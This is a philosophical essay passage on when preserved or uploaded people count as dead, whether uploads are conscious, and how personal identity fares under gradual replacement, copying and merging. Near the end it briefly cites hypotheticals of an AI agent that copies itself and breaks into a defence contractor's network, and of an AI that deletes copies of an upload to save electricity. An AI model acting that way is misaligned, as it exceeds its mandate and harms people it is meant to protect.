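People lose consciousness within about 30 seconds of the heart stopping. According to the 2018 review *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, nobody knows how long circulation must stop before revival becomes impossible. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) showed that individual cells can be revived later than most scientists had assumed.

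The researchers used the heads of pigs already slaughtered for food, so no animal died for the experiment. In the final study, they connected 32 brains to a pump four hours after death and circulated a blood substitute through the arteries for six hours at body temperature. The fluid reached even the smallest vessels. Arteries widened in response to a drug, immune cells in the brain reacted to a bacterial toxin, and the tissue consumed oxygen and sugar and gave off carbon dioxide. The team later cut slices from the hippocampus, and the neurons they tested still fired when stimulated. Brains that received a plain control fluid swelled and fell apart, and brains left alone decayed.

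Electrodes on the surface of the treated brains recorded no electrical activity, including the organised kind that goes with awareness. But the fluid contained drugs that block neural activity, and Vrselja and colleagues suggest that washing these out may explain why neurons fired in the slices but not in the whole brains. The team also kept anaesthetics at hand and were ready to cool any brain that began to show global activity. The experiment therefore can't show whether a pig's brain could wake up after four hours.

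The legal significance of the pig experiment depends on what "functions" covers. If the word includes the work of individual cells, the pigs had not irreversibly lost all brain function four hours after slaughter. If it covers only what the brain does as a whole, such as waking and breathing, the experiment restored no brain function.

The word "irreversible" raises another difficulty, which will grow as experiments improve. If it means that no available treatment could reverse the loss, a patient in a village might be dead while another in the same condition near a well-equipped hospital is alive. If it means that no possible treatment ever could, hardly anyone declared dead today is certainly dead, because nobody knows what medicine will be able to do in five hundred years. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who supports freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, accepts this consequence.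 He counts a person as dead only when the structures that held her memory and character are so damaged that nobody could work out their original state with any technology.

The word "permanent" avoids guesses about future medicine but makes death depend on what other people do. Two preserved brains could be in the same condition today, even though doctors will revive one in 2150 and a power cut will thaw the other in 2090. By the panel's test, only the second person is dead today.

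### How far brain emulation has got

Uploading a brain would require much more than keeping its cells alive. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a *simulation*, which matches a brain's outputs, from an *emulation*, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on Ada's diary would be a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

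By late 2025 researchers had complete wiring diagrams, showing every neuron and synapse, only for small animals. They had about ten for the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and several for the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000. The largest piece mapped in a mouse was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000 neurons, about 0.2% of the brain. In a human sample of the same size, people had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Mapping cost around $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

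A wiring diagram also has to be turned into a working simulation. Models of the whole fly brain correctly predict responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming, but simulations near the size of a human brain use simplified neurons and don't reproduce any actual person's wiring. No team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and hormones are among the candidates. Engineers may therefore have to settle a version of the hypothalamus dispute when they choose what to leave out.

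### Ada in four states

Suppose all this works one day. A clinic preserves Ada's brain. Later it slices and scans the brain, which destroys it, and stores the data. Somebody runs the data as an upload, and years later somebody else pauses it for a century.

| Question | Preserved brain | Stored scan, never run | Running upload | Paused upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do her heart and lungs work? | No | She has none | Only simulated ones, if any | She has none |
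| Does her brain work? | No | It no longer exists | A computer does its work | Nothing is running |
| Can the activity start again? | Unknown | Yes, on a computer | It is going on now | Yes, at once |
| Is anyone conscious? | No | No | Disputed | No |

The ordinary tests for death are easy to apply to the preserved brain. It has no blood flow and no activity, and the only doubt is whether this is "irreversible". *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* reports that some neuroscientists think long-term memory is stored in physical structure, namely the connections between neurons and their strengths. If they are right, and the clinic kept that structure intact, Ada is not dead by Merkle's test. By the UDDA, she is dead unless somebody can restore the brain.

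The tests rely on organs that the scan and the upload don't have. A doctor checks the brain stem by shining a light into the patient's eyes, and checks breathing by letting carbon dioxide build up in her blood. An upload with a simulated body could pass simulated versions of both tests, but this would matter only if a simulated breath counts as a breath. Taken literally, the UDDA implies that Ada is dead even though the upload talks, because her brain has irreversibly lost all its functions. Few people would think that this settles the matter, because the drafters were thinking about ventilators. Until now, nobody has had to decide whether "brain function" means only what a brain does or also includes the same kind of activity in something else.

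The paused upload looks the least dead of the inactive cases. Surgeons already do something comparable when they cool a patient to about 18°C, stop her circulation and operate while her EEG is flat. They don't declare her dead, because they intend to warm her up again. Yet a paused upload and a scan that has never been run may be the same kind of file. If the possibility of starting one of them means Ada isn't dead, it's hard to see why the other is different, except that running the scan for the first time also raises the question of whether the result would be her.

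### Whether an upload would be conscious

Veatch tied death to the loss of consciousness, so on his view much depends on whether the running upload has any experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that a system organised in exactly the right way would have them, whatever it was made of. He imagines replacing someone's neurons, one by one, with chips that do the same job, so that her behaviour never changes. If chips can't support experience, hers must either vanish when one particular chip goes in, which seems arbitrary, or fade while she goes on sincerely reporting bright colours. Chalmers finds it implausible that an attentive, rational person could be so wrong about her own mind. Some blind patients with brain damage insist that they can see, but their thinking is impaired, and Chalmers assumes hers is not. The argument also assumes that a chip could do everything relevant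 that a neuron does, which a biologist may not accept.

John Searle argued against this family of views in 1980. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he saw no reason why a simulated brain should produce a mind. Defenders of uploading answer that a simulated adding machine really does add. Their argument works only if consciousness is like adding in this respect. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness may depend on being alive, because the brain's basic task is to predict and regulate the state of a body that has to stay alive. Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch don't think biology is required, but they hold that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of the hardware causally affect one another. On their theory, an ordinary computer that emulated Ada perfectly would have almost no consciousness, though a machine physically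 wired like her brain might have a great deal.

An upload could also be conscious without being alive. Many biologists describe living things as chemical systems that build and maintain their own parts, and an upload relies on technicians to replace its disks. By that standard it isn't alive, however happy it is or however long it lasts. Someone who cares about Ada might reasonably care more about whether she is conscious than whether she is alive.

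A reporter could probably answer whether the file is intact, whether the process is running and, since the predictor forecasts the future, whether anyone will restart a paused upload. "Is she conscious?" is hard in a different way from "Is she alive?" because it may have a definite answer that nobody knows how to find. If so, it is a narrow question, but training on ordinary people could not distinguish a reporter that detects a certain organisation from one that detects a living brain. Asking the upload would not help either, because a faithful emulation of Ada would call itself conscious whether or not it was.

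## The same person: uploading and gradual replacement

Even if the upload that gives its name as Ada is conscious, her brother has to decide whether to mourn her, because the upload might be Ada or someone new with her memories.

In ordinary English, it is easy to confuse two meanings of "the same person". A woman may say that her husband hasn't been the same person since the war, meaning that his character changed. She still believes that the man whoone day came back is the man who went away. *One—But Not the Same* illustrates this with an old story about a boy who ends up as a general. Anyone who tells it with a single "he" has already described one individual, however much the boy changed. Philosophers call being one and the same individual *numerical identity*, and exact likeness *qualitative identity*. Identical twins may be very alike, but they are two individuals. Ada's brother is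 asking about numerical identity, and the question is hard even when there is only one person before the change and one after it.

### Bodies, minds and souls

On *biological* accounts, Ada survives as long as her living body, or at least her brain, survives. On *psychological* accounts, she survives if a later person's mind continues hers in the right way, with memories, intentions and character that come from her present ones. Memories fade, so most versions require only an overlapping chain, in which Ada at 70 remembers being 50, and at 50 she remembered being 30. On *further-fact* accounts, being Ada involves something beyond any continuity of body or mind, and the most familiar candidate is a soul.

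Three things might happen to her. A scanner might record and destroy her brain, and an upload would then start running. Tiny devices inside her skull might replace her neurons one at a time over a year. Or she might keep her brain but improve it bit by bit for thirty years, until she shares few memories, tastes or opinions with the woman she was at the start.

| Account | Scanned and destroyed | Neurons replaced over a year | Slowly enhanced |
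|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dies | Disputed | Survives |
| Psychological | Survives, if a scan is an acceptable cause | Survives | Survives, if each change is small |
| Soul | Depends on where the soul goes | Depends on where the soul goes | Presumably survives |

Versions of the biological account disagree about the slow replacement. Someone who thinks Ada is an animal may compare the devices to an artificial heart, since the rest of her body is still alive. Someone who thinks she survives only if her brain does will say she died at some point during the year. The last row raises a different problem, because if souls have no detectable effects, a predictor that forecasts physical events perfectly might contain nothing about Ada's soul for a reporter to translate.

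In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater denies that a psychological account of identity allows a person to survive uploading. He argues that the leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing, and that only abstract things, such as the text of a novel, can be transmitted. If Ada is like a text, she can survive as an upload, but there could also be many Adas, just as there can be many copies of a novel.

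### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

The best-known argument that slow replacement preserves a person is in Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014). In his example, with the subject renamed from Dave to Ada, surgeons replace 1% of her brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the old tissue did, so after 100 months none of the original brain is left. Ada₀ is Ada before the first operation, and Adaₙ is the person in her body after *n* months.

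1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Adaₙ₊₁ is the same person as Adaₙ.
2. If that is so, Ada₁₀₀ is the same person as Ada₀.
3. Therefore Ada₁₀₀ is the same person as Ada₀.

Premise 2 repeatedly applies the rule of identity that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. The dispute is about premise 1. Anyone who denies it must hold that in some month, replacing 1% of a brain ended a life. Chalmers can then divide that month's operation into smaller ones, until the fatal step is the replacement of a single neuron. It is hard to accept that such a small change would be fatal, because people lose neurons all the time.

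Chalmers strengthens the case by supposing that the process takes hours and that Ada is awake throughout. Replacing one neuron doesn't interrupt her consciousness. If her consciousness continues from each moment to the next, it continues through the whole process as a single stream. He argues that the original person survives if there is a single stream.

The surgeons could then work faster, finishing in minutes or seconds. If Ada survives when replacement takes a few seconds, it is hard to see why she would die when it takes no time at all. The argument that she survives slow replacement therefore extends to instant destructive uploading. Chalmers admits that the case weakens as the surgeons speed up, because they would be replacing larger pieces at once.

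One reply is that premise 1 may have the same flaw as the claim that a child is still a child a day later. Perhaps "same person" has borderline cases, or Ada survives only to a degree that shrinks every month. Chalmers finds degrees of survival counterintuitive and points out that the ordinary replacement of matter in people's brains might then be slowly killing everyone. The comparison isn't exact, because a neuron stays in place and keeps working while its molecules are replaced, whereas the surgeons take the neuron out.

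Another reply is that a person could survive slow replacement but not instant uploading. If carpenters replace every plank of a ship over the years, most people think it is still the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch in another yard is a new one. The stages in between may carry identity from the old thing to the new. Chalmers considers this the best reply available to pessimists about instant uploading.

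Some pessimists go further and deny that slowness matters. Whether the procedure takes a year or an instant, it ends with the original neurons gone and a machine running the same pattern. If destroying and copying all the neurons at once kills Ada, doing it one neuron at a time may just kill her more slowly. Chalmers's premise that speed makes no difference in principle can't settle this, because it can support either conclusion. He uses it to argue from survival in the slow case to survival in the fast one, but a pessimist can use it to argue from death in the fast case to death in the slow one. The answer therefore depends largely on which starting point seems more certain. Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is survival, but he is unsure about the destructive kind and would hesitate before trying it.

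He also predicts that if gradual uploading happens, most people will come to believe it preserves the person, because their friends will go through it and behave just as before. He is probably right about what people will believe. But the friends' behaviour is not evidence either way, because perfect substitutes for neurons would produce it whether or not the original person had survived.

### One operation, described twice

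Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, described a single procedure in two ways that lead to opposite conclusions. In one, a machine swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B. Beforehand, each chooses, on selfish grounds, which body should receive $100,000 after the swap and which should be tortured. Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures that body instead. The person in it remembers being A and complains that this isn't what he chose. A and B seem to have swapped bodies, and A seems to have been wise to worry about B's body and not his own.

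In the other account, somebody tells A that he will be tortured tomorrow. He also tells A that before the torture he will lose all his memories, including his memory of this conversation, and receive new ones that fit the life of another living person. This doesn't comfort A, who still fears the pain and now also fears losing his mind first. Yet the account describes one half of the swap, leaving out what happens to B.

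To look for the mistake, Williams lists six things that might happen to A before the torture:

1. He loses all his memories.
2. He loses his memories and his character changes.
3. He also gets invented memories.
4. The new memories and character match B's.
5. They come from B's brain, and B is unharmed.
6. The machine also gives B the memories and character that A had.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in case 1, and no later change seems to remove that reason. Case 6 differs from case 5 only in what happens to somebody else, but case 6 is the body swap that seemed to put A out of danger.

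Williams leans, without much confidence, towards the body. The swap is convincing partly because the experimenter arranged it to be. If he had stopped at case 5, or given two people A's memories, nobody would have known what to say. Williams concludes that A, choosing selfishly, should let B's body have the pain, though he calls this choice risky. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021) describes a contrast that has occupied many later writers. Imagining the procedure from the inside supports a bodily account, while imagining it from the outside supports a psychological one.

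A clinic could likewise influence Ada by how it describes a procedure. It could tell her that it will transfer her to a computer on Thursday, or that on Thursday its staff will destroy her brain and start a program that remembers being her. Both descriptions are of the same procedure, but she would probably welcome one more than the other. Anyone training a reporter on such cases would have to choose how to word the question, and that choice might determine the answer.

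### From Ada to Greta Garbo

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) turned Williams's short list into a long range of cases, each almost the same as the next. A surgeon has many switches, each of which removes a few of the patient's memories, adds a few that fit Napoleon's life and makes the patient's character slightly more like Napoleon's. No single switch seems able to end a life, so the patient seems to survive even if the surgeon flips them all. In a separate range, surgeons replace anywhere from 1% to 100% of the patient's cells with exact duplicates, and again no percentage seems critical. Together the two ranges suggest that either a continuing body or a continuing mind is enough for survival.

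Parfit then combined them in the *Combined Spectrum*. At one end, nothing happens to Ada. In the next case, surgeons replace a few of her cells with slightly different ones. She wakes with slightly different eyes, one or two apparent memories of the life of the film star Greta Garbo, and a new enjoyment of acting. Further along, she has more of Garbo's cells and memories and fewer of her own. At the far end, scientists destroy Ada and build a copy of the thirty-year-old Garbo out of new matter.

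That copy is not Ada, so this time nobody can say she survives in every case. Either there is a sharp boundary, where a few more cells and one more false memory decide whether she lives or dies, or some of the middle cases have no answer. Parfit finds the boundary much harder to believe in. He concludes that in those middle cases, "Would she be Ada?" is an *empty question*. Someone who knew which cells and memories were left would know everything, and "she is Ada" and "she is someone else, partly like Ada" would be two descriptions of the same outcome. He compares this to a club that stops meeting and restarts years later under the same name and rules. Nobody thinks there is a hidden fact about whether it is the same club.

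The argument assumes that a person's mind depends on the state of her brain cells. If a soul carried Ada's memories and character, the operations would turn out differently, and she might remain entirely herself up to some percentage and then suddenly become somebody else. Parfit allows that this would be evidence of a real boundary, but he thinks that what we know about brains counts against it. If he is right, we would learn nothing from performing the operations, because even when a patient woke and denied being Ada, her denial would not prove anything about who she was.

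### Whether the middle cases have an answer

Epistemicists say that the spectrum has a sharp boundary that nobody can find. Parfit objects that neighbouring cases differ too trivially for one to be survival and the other death. An epistemicist can answer that childhood has a last day, even though that day barely differs from the next. This saves the boundary, but Ada would have little reason to care which side of such a trivial boundary she was on. A believer in souls doesn't have that problem, since losing one's soul would not be trivial.

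People could also choose where to draw the line between surviving and dying. Parfit replies that an arbitrary line between two nearly identical cases can't make one as good as ordinary survival and the other as bad as death. Williams thinks such decisions suit lawyers who have to award disputed property to somebody, but give A no reason to stop being afraid.

Williams's deeper objection is that no feeling seems right for a person facing a borderline case. If he hears that one of five people, himself included, will be hurt, he can be partly afraid and partly hopeful, because it will either be him or not. If he hears that it is undecidable whether he will be the one in pain, neither fear nor relief seems right. If he imagines the pain as his own, he has already assumed that it will be his, and if he decides that he can't imagine it that way, he seems to have assumed that it won't. Parfit himself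 says it is very hard to believe that the question is empty. The difficulty is real, but it may only show that people have no emotion suited to a borderline case, since they have never needed one.

Other critics distrust the whole method of using thought experiments. Kathleen Wilkes complained in *Real People* (1988) that stories about brain swaps leave out most of what readers need to know about the worlds in which they are set. According to *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, she and like-minded critics hold that applying familiar concepts so far from the actual world is little better than guessing. Tamar Gendler argued in 2002 that judgments about an imaginary case are likely to be unreliable when the case separates things that have always happened to go together. She was criticizing Parfit's use of people who divide in two, but her argument also bears on cases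 that separate mind from body, since those have always gone together too.

These criticisms weaken attempts to find out what a person is by imagining someone halfway through being turned into Greta Garbo, but they don't help anyone who has to decide Ada's case. If people's judgments become unreliable once body and mind separate, they will still be unreliable when an engineer actually separates them.

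### What philosophers and other people answer

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked professional philosophers about teletransportation and uploading. In teletransportation, a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In uploading, a digital emulation replaces the brain. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey, though not all saw every question.

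| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers | Number answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransportation | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% | 1,576 |
| Uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 1,017 |

The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer. Fewer philosophers thought people would survive uploading than teletransportation, possibly because some doubt that a computer could be conscious. Teletransportation doesn't raise that doubt, since the duplicate has an ordinary living brain, and philosophers are almost evenly divided about it. The uploading question didn't say whether the replacement was fast or slow, so some of the disagreement may come from people imagining different procedures. Philosophers who thought people would survive teletransportation tended to think the same about uploading, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post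 about the results.

A philosopher's general theory of personal identity only loosely predicts their answer about survival. Chalmers breaks down the responses to the 2009 survey, which asked about teletransportation but not uploading. Among philosophers who favoured a psychological account, 67% answered survival and 22% death. Among those who favoured a biological account, 12% answered survival and 70% death, and among those who believed in a further fact, 33% and 47%.

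People without philosophical training may be more willing to say that a person survives. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports a test of Williams's pair of cases on 1,517 Americans recruited online, of whom 784 were excluded for skipping questions or failing a comprehension check. Each of the remaining 733 read one of eight stories in which doctors either moved "your" brain into a new body or wiped it clean to stop an infection. The stories also varied in whether the procedure went to plan and whether painful injections followed. In all eight groups, most people said that they would survive or would feel the pain, even when, as the researchers saw it, neither mind nor body carried over. An earlier study by Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno found a modest effect of memory. On a scale from 0 to 9, average agreement that the patient survived was 5.95 if the memories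 survived and 4.09 if they didn't. The study also found no difference between responses to stories about "you" and stories about a stranger.

The researchers conclude that most people think survival requires very little, and that their judgments are consistent, contrary to what Williams expected. This may be right, but the wording may have contributed to the result. The stories with injections asked whether "you" will feel the pain, which invites readers to assume that they still exist. *Folk concepts of person and identity* also found that lay people don't treat a continuing mind as necessary, and it warns that experiments of this kind may fail to distinguish being the same individual from being similar to how one was before.

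### Calling the question unambiguous

Narrow elicitation covers only unambiguous questions. Informed people disagree about whether someone who is teletransported remains the same person, even when they are given the physical facts. The question is therefore a borderline case if we judge ambiguity by whether competent speakers agree.

There may still be a right answer. If a psychological account is correct, the duplicate is the original person and 40% of the philosophers are wrong. If people have souls, the description leaves out a fact. But to train a reporter on either assumption, its developers would have to decide which theory of identity is true, and the restriction to unambiguous questions is meant to avoid such decisions. The developers could still ask whether Ada's brain is intact, how many of her neurons are original and what the upload remembers. Her brother could learn a great deal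 from those answers, but he might still not know whether to mourn her.

Slow replacement is harder to guard against than a scan because there may be no single day on which Ada's identity is in doubt. Replacing her 86 billion neurons over a year would remove about 236 million a day, or 0.27% of them. If the AI asked every evening whether she was the person who woke up that morning, nearly everyone would agree that she was. After 365 clear answers in a row, the AI could still end up with someone many philosophers would refuse to call Ada. To notice the problem, it would have to compare her with the woman who existed a year earlier, and that comparison never happens in a delegation chain where each person judges only the next day.

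## One person or several: copied and merged minds

In the cases so far, there was one Ada before each change and at most one afterwards. But a scan of her brain is a file, so a clinic could run it on two computers at once. Both uploads would remember lying down in the scanner, and both would say they were Ada. Philosophers call it *fission* when one person continues as two or more, and *merger* or fusion when two or more people continue as one. Fission is awkward for the view that Ada survives wherever her mind continues, because her mind continues in both uploads and she can't be two people.

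### Why a double success is not a failure

The best-known discussion is by Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*. He borrowed an example from the philosopher David Wiggins, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a man's brain into two new bodies. Each of the resulting people has his character and seems to remember his life. The example doesn't depend on whether computers can be conscious, and part of it is real, because people have survived with half their brain destroyed. If Ada has the operation, the argument goes like this:

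1. If only the left half of her brain survived, Ada would survive in the new body.
2. The same is true of the right half.
3. If both halves survive, there are two people afterwards. They could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met.
4. Ada can't be identical to both, and nothing makes her one of them rather than the other.
5. But her relation to each is the same as it would have been if the other half had died. "How could a double success be a failure?"
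6. So this relation contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, although here it isn't identity.

Parfit argues that what matters in survival is mostly psychological continuity. He compares a man who regards fission as death to one who regards a drug that doubles his years of life as death. When one person splits into two, the extra years run at the same time. The original person may stop existing, but Parfit says that treating this as dying is "to confuse nought with two".

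Someone who wants to go on being Ada can object to step 6. She gets continuity whether one half survives or both do, but she keeps her identity only if one does. Parfit can answer that this difference depends entirely on what happened to the other half, which seems too minor to decide whether she lives or dies. I find this convincing about survival, but it leaves open whether fission would be pleasant for the two resulting people, who would remember the same marriage and own the same flat.

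Parfit also considers the idea that Ada goes on as one person with two bodies and a divided mind. He finds a divided mind conceivable, and imagines disconnecting the halves of his brain during a maths exam, trying a different calculation with each, and then reuniting them to write up the better one. But two people who never reunite are hard to describe as one person. Saying that the two together make up Ada doesn't help either, because if they fought a duel, three people would be fighting, one on each side and Ada on both.

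### Two people all along, or neither of them

David Lewis tried to keep the ordinary belief that identity matters. He thought of a person as stretched out in time and made up of shorter stages. If Ada is going to divide, two people have shared her stages all along, and the operation merely separates them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* compares them to two roads that run together for a stretch and then fork.

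The main objection is that the number of people in Ada's kitchen this morning would depend on what a clinic does next year. *Lewis and multiple occupancy* (1999) gives Lewis's reply, which is to count people as one if they are the same at the time in question. The two future Adas share everything this morning, so they count as one. But on his view there are still two people in the kitchen, and neither can tell that the other is there.

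Parfit also objected that if one of the two dies soon after the split and the other lives for decades, the first has survived only through somebody else. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answered that before the split the two share every thought, so neither can wish for her own survival in particular. They can have only the weak wish that at least one of them survives, or the strong wish that both do. He thinks the weak wish is the important one. He gives the example of insurance in which a clinic records your mind from time to time and, if you die, plays the latest recording into a fresh body. Anyone satisfied with that must have the weak wish, because the person who walked out after the last recording does die. But Lewis's answer works only before the split, because afterwards the Ada who dies early has thoughts of her own and can wish for her own survival.

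Robert Nozick's *closest continuer* theory (1981) avoids having two people in the kitchen. A later person is Ada if she continues Ada closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. If two people tie, neither is Ada. Whether an upload in Leeds is Ada may then depend on whether a second one is running in Osaka, even if neither ever affects the other. *Fission, Fusion and Intrinsic Facts* (2005) identifies such unexplained correlations between separate things as the theory's fundamental flaw, but grants that the case against them depends on wider questions in metaphysics. *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (2004) is more sympathetic, presenting the theory as an attempt to solve a problem that nobody can solve without letting outside facts bear on who a person is.

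The theory also has a strange implication for Ada. Suppose each half-brain transplant has an independent 80% chance of working. With one attempt, she has an 80% chance of surviving. With two attempts, the chance that exactly one works is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. There is a 64% chance that both work, in which case neither patient is Ada under the theory. So the second attempt reduces her chance of survival from 80% to 32%, while raising the chance that somebody wakes up with her mind from 80% to 96%. I doubt that many people would refuse the second attempt, which suggests that they care about whether somebody wakes up with their mind.

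### Merged and overlapping minds

Two Adas who have lived apart may want to become one again. In Parfit's account of fusion, the resulting person seems to remember both lives and keeps any tastes and plans that don't conflict. Someone who likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice could merge with someone who likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua without either losing a taste or a plan. Opposite preferences of equal strength cancel out, so a Labour voter and a Conservative voter become a floating voter. Parfit thinks fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly death, and concludes that what matters in survival comes in degrees. Two Adas who merged after a day apart would lose almost nothing, but after forty years they might lose much of what each cared about.

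Merging two minds raises the question of how many subjects there are during the process. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that someone has together, such as tasting tea while remembering a childhood holiday. They use an example from the philosopher Luke Roelofs, in which two brains become one, a single neural connection at a time. There are two subjects at the start and one at the end, so either one connection suddenly changes the number, or at some stage the number isn't definitely one or two. They find the sudden change much harder to believe.

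In one thought experiment, two aliens share a small piece of brain tissue. Each has a million experiences of her own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor. They are plausibly two subjects. In another case, a million experiences are shared, but a green dot on the left and a red dot on the right never appear in the same experience. This is plausibly one subject, very slightly divided. If the aliens' brains slowly fuse, the first case turns into the second, and neither "one" nor "two" fits the stages in between. An orbiting AI with 200 robots on the ground, each with its own processor, might be one subject if the links between them are dense enough and 201 if they are sparse.

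This is the same reasoning as in the case of the last day of childhood, and an epistemicist can still insist that there is a hidden boundary. A supporter of Tononi's theory of consciousness can too, because the theory's mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that, under the theory, tiny structural differences can then make arbitrarily large differences to that number.

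Human cases give this argument only limited support. Noonan's *Personal Identity* (1989) describes epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain. When experimenters showed "pencil" to one half and "toothbrush" to the other, the patient's hands searched separately behind a screen, and each rejected the object that the other was looking for. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry concluded that each half had its own sphere of awareness, but these results came from tests designed to give the halves different information. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also mention the Hogan twins, who have overlapping brains and different personalities, and can report each other's sensory experiences. Nobody has shown that any of these people amounts to one and a half subjects, though the cases do weaken the assumption that every skull contains exactly one separate mind.

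Many people argue that conscious subjects must be countable because nobody can imagine tasting tea and remembering a holiday in experiences that are only partly unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that imagining this would require a single unified experience of something that isn't unified, so our failure to do it doesn't show that subjects must be countable. I think they are right, but their answer only removes an objection and doesn't establish that uncountable subjects are possible.

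A better defence of counting treats subjects like overlapping sets. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share most of their members, but they are still exactly two sets. By this method, the aliens with the green and red dots are two subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject that result because the pair would behave and feel almost exactly like one subject. So there may always be a whole number, but it won't always be the one people want when they ask how many subjects there are.

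### A thousand Adas at the polls

Laws also depend on counting people. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that ordinary democratic principles would give political control to any digital minds that copied themselves into a large enough majority.

Suppose Ada, an uploaded person, is one of 1,000 voters in a town, and the other 999 oppose her plan for the railway station. She makes 999 copies of herself before the vote and wins by 1,000 to 999. The copies then merge, and the town is left with a plan that 999 of its 1,000 voters dislike. She would have needed fewer copies if some of her neighbours had agreed with her. With 399 of them for the plan and 600 against, 201 copies would have given her side a majority of 601 to 600.

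Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves like this, they would change their constitutions to stop it. One option is to make Ada share her vote with her copies, so that each has a thousandth of a vote and she loses by 999 to 1. That seems fair at first, but less so forty years later, when a copy with her own job, family and opinions still has a thousandth of a vote because of something Ada did before the copy existed. The town could instead give copies full votes after a waiting period, as it does with children, but then Ada could still win by waiting.

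A right not to be deleted has a similar problem. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" digital minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. They also note that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the old one. Deleting a copy after five minutes kills someone if the copy is a new person, but destroys five minutes of memories if it is another instance. If the law protected only the last remaining Ada, any Ada could be deleted while another existed, even after years of living her own life. If it protected every copy, Ada could oblige the town to run 999 more computers forever by copying herself.

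Ada might also agree, before the copying, that one copy will do her accounts for a year and then accept deletion. Both Adas will remember agreeing. Parfit calls this *quasi-memory*, which is like memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's. He suggests that there could be quasi-promises too, but points out that a man torn between duty and desire can't solve his problem by dividing in two and assigning the duty to one of the resulting people, because that person will be just as torn. The Ada who has to do the accounts will likewise dislike them as much as the original Ada did. Ada could have the clinic edit the copy to enjoy accounts, but the copy's agreement would then mostly be evidence that the editing had worked. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether there is something wrong with engineering a mind's preferences to secure its consent, and compare it to genetically engineering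 dispositions in children.

Copying also makes it harder to assign blame. If Ada committed a fraud before dividing, punishing both Adas would mean punishing two people for one fraud, but punishing neither would give criminals a reason to divide. If the crime happened after the division, the court has to find out which copy committed it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. Something in the swarm, which also includes other companies' AIs, gets into a defence contractor's network. The original agent and its copies might be one agent or 18, and punishing the wrong one won't deter the one that broke in.

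Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, which can hold property and be sued. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since a mistake could lose them the computing power they need. If this works, courts can fine the company without knowing how many agents are inside it. This is a sensible way to assign liability, but it wouldn't help a town decide how many votes the Adas should have. And if a thousand Adas shared one bank account, they could all lose money because one of them misbehaved.

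### Keeping Ada alive a thousand times

An AI is instructed to keep Ada, an uploaded person, alive. There are now 1,000 of her, and the AI deletes 999 to save electricity. It has obeyed the instruction on Lewis's weak reading, which requires at least one Ada to survive, but has violated it 999 times on the strong reading, which requires all of them to survive. If the AI pauses them instead, it may or may not have violated the strong reading, because it is unclear whether a paused upload is alive. Even before any copying happens, the weak reading gives the AI a reason to make many spare copies of Ada, whereas the strong reading gives it a reason to make none, because each copy could die.

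Suppose a fire threatens the building, and the AI can save either Ada's brother or the computers running 999 of the Adas. The remaining Ada is safe elsewhere. The AI's only aim is for as few people as possible to die.

| How to count the Adas | It saves the brother | It saves the 999 Adas | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies are one person | Nobody dies | One person dies | Saving the brother |
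| Each copy is a person | 999 people die | One person dies | Saving the Adas |

The facts and the aim are the same in both rows, but the ranking reverses. It would reverse even if a copy counted for very little. If losing one copy is as bad as losing a fraction *w* of a person, saving the brother means a loss equal to 999*w* people, and saving the Adas means a loss of one. Saving the Adas is better whenever *w* is more than 1/999, or about 0.1%. Copies made five minutes ago might count for less than that, and copies that have lived separately for forty years surely count for more, but nobody knows when they would cross the threshold. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* raises the same difficulty for anyone who adds up welfare across minds with unclear boundaries.

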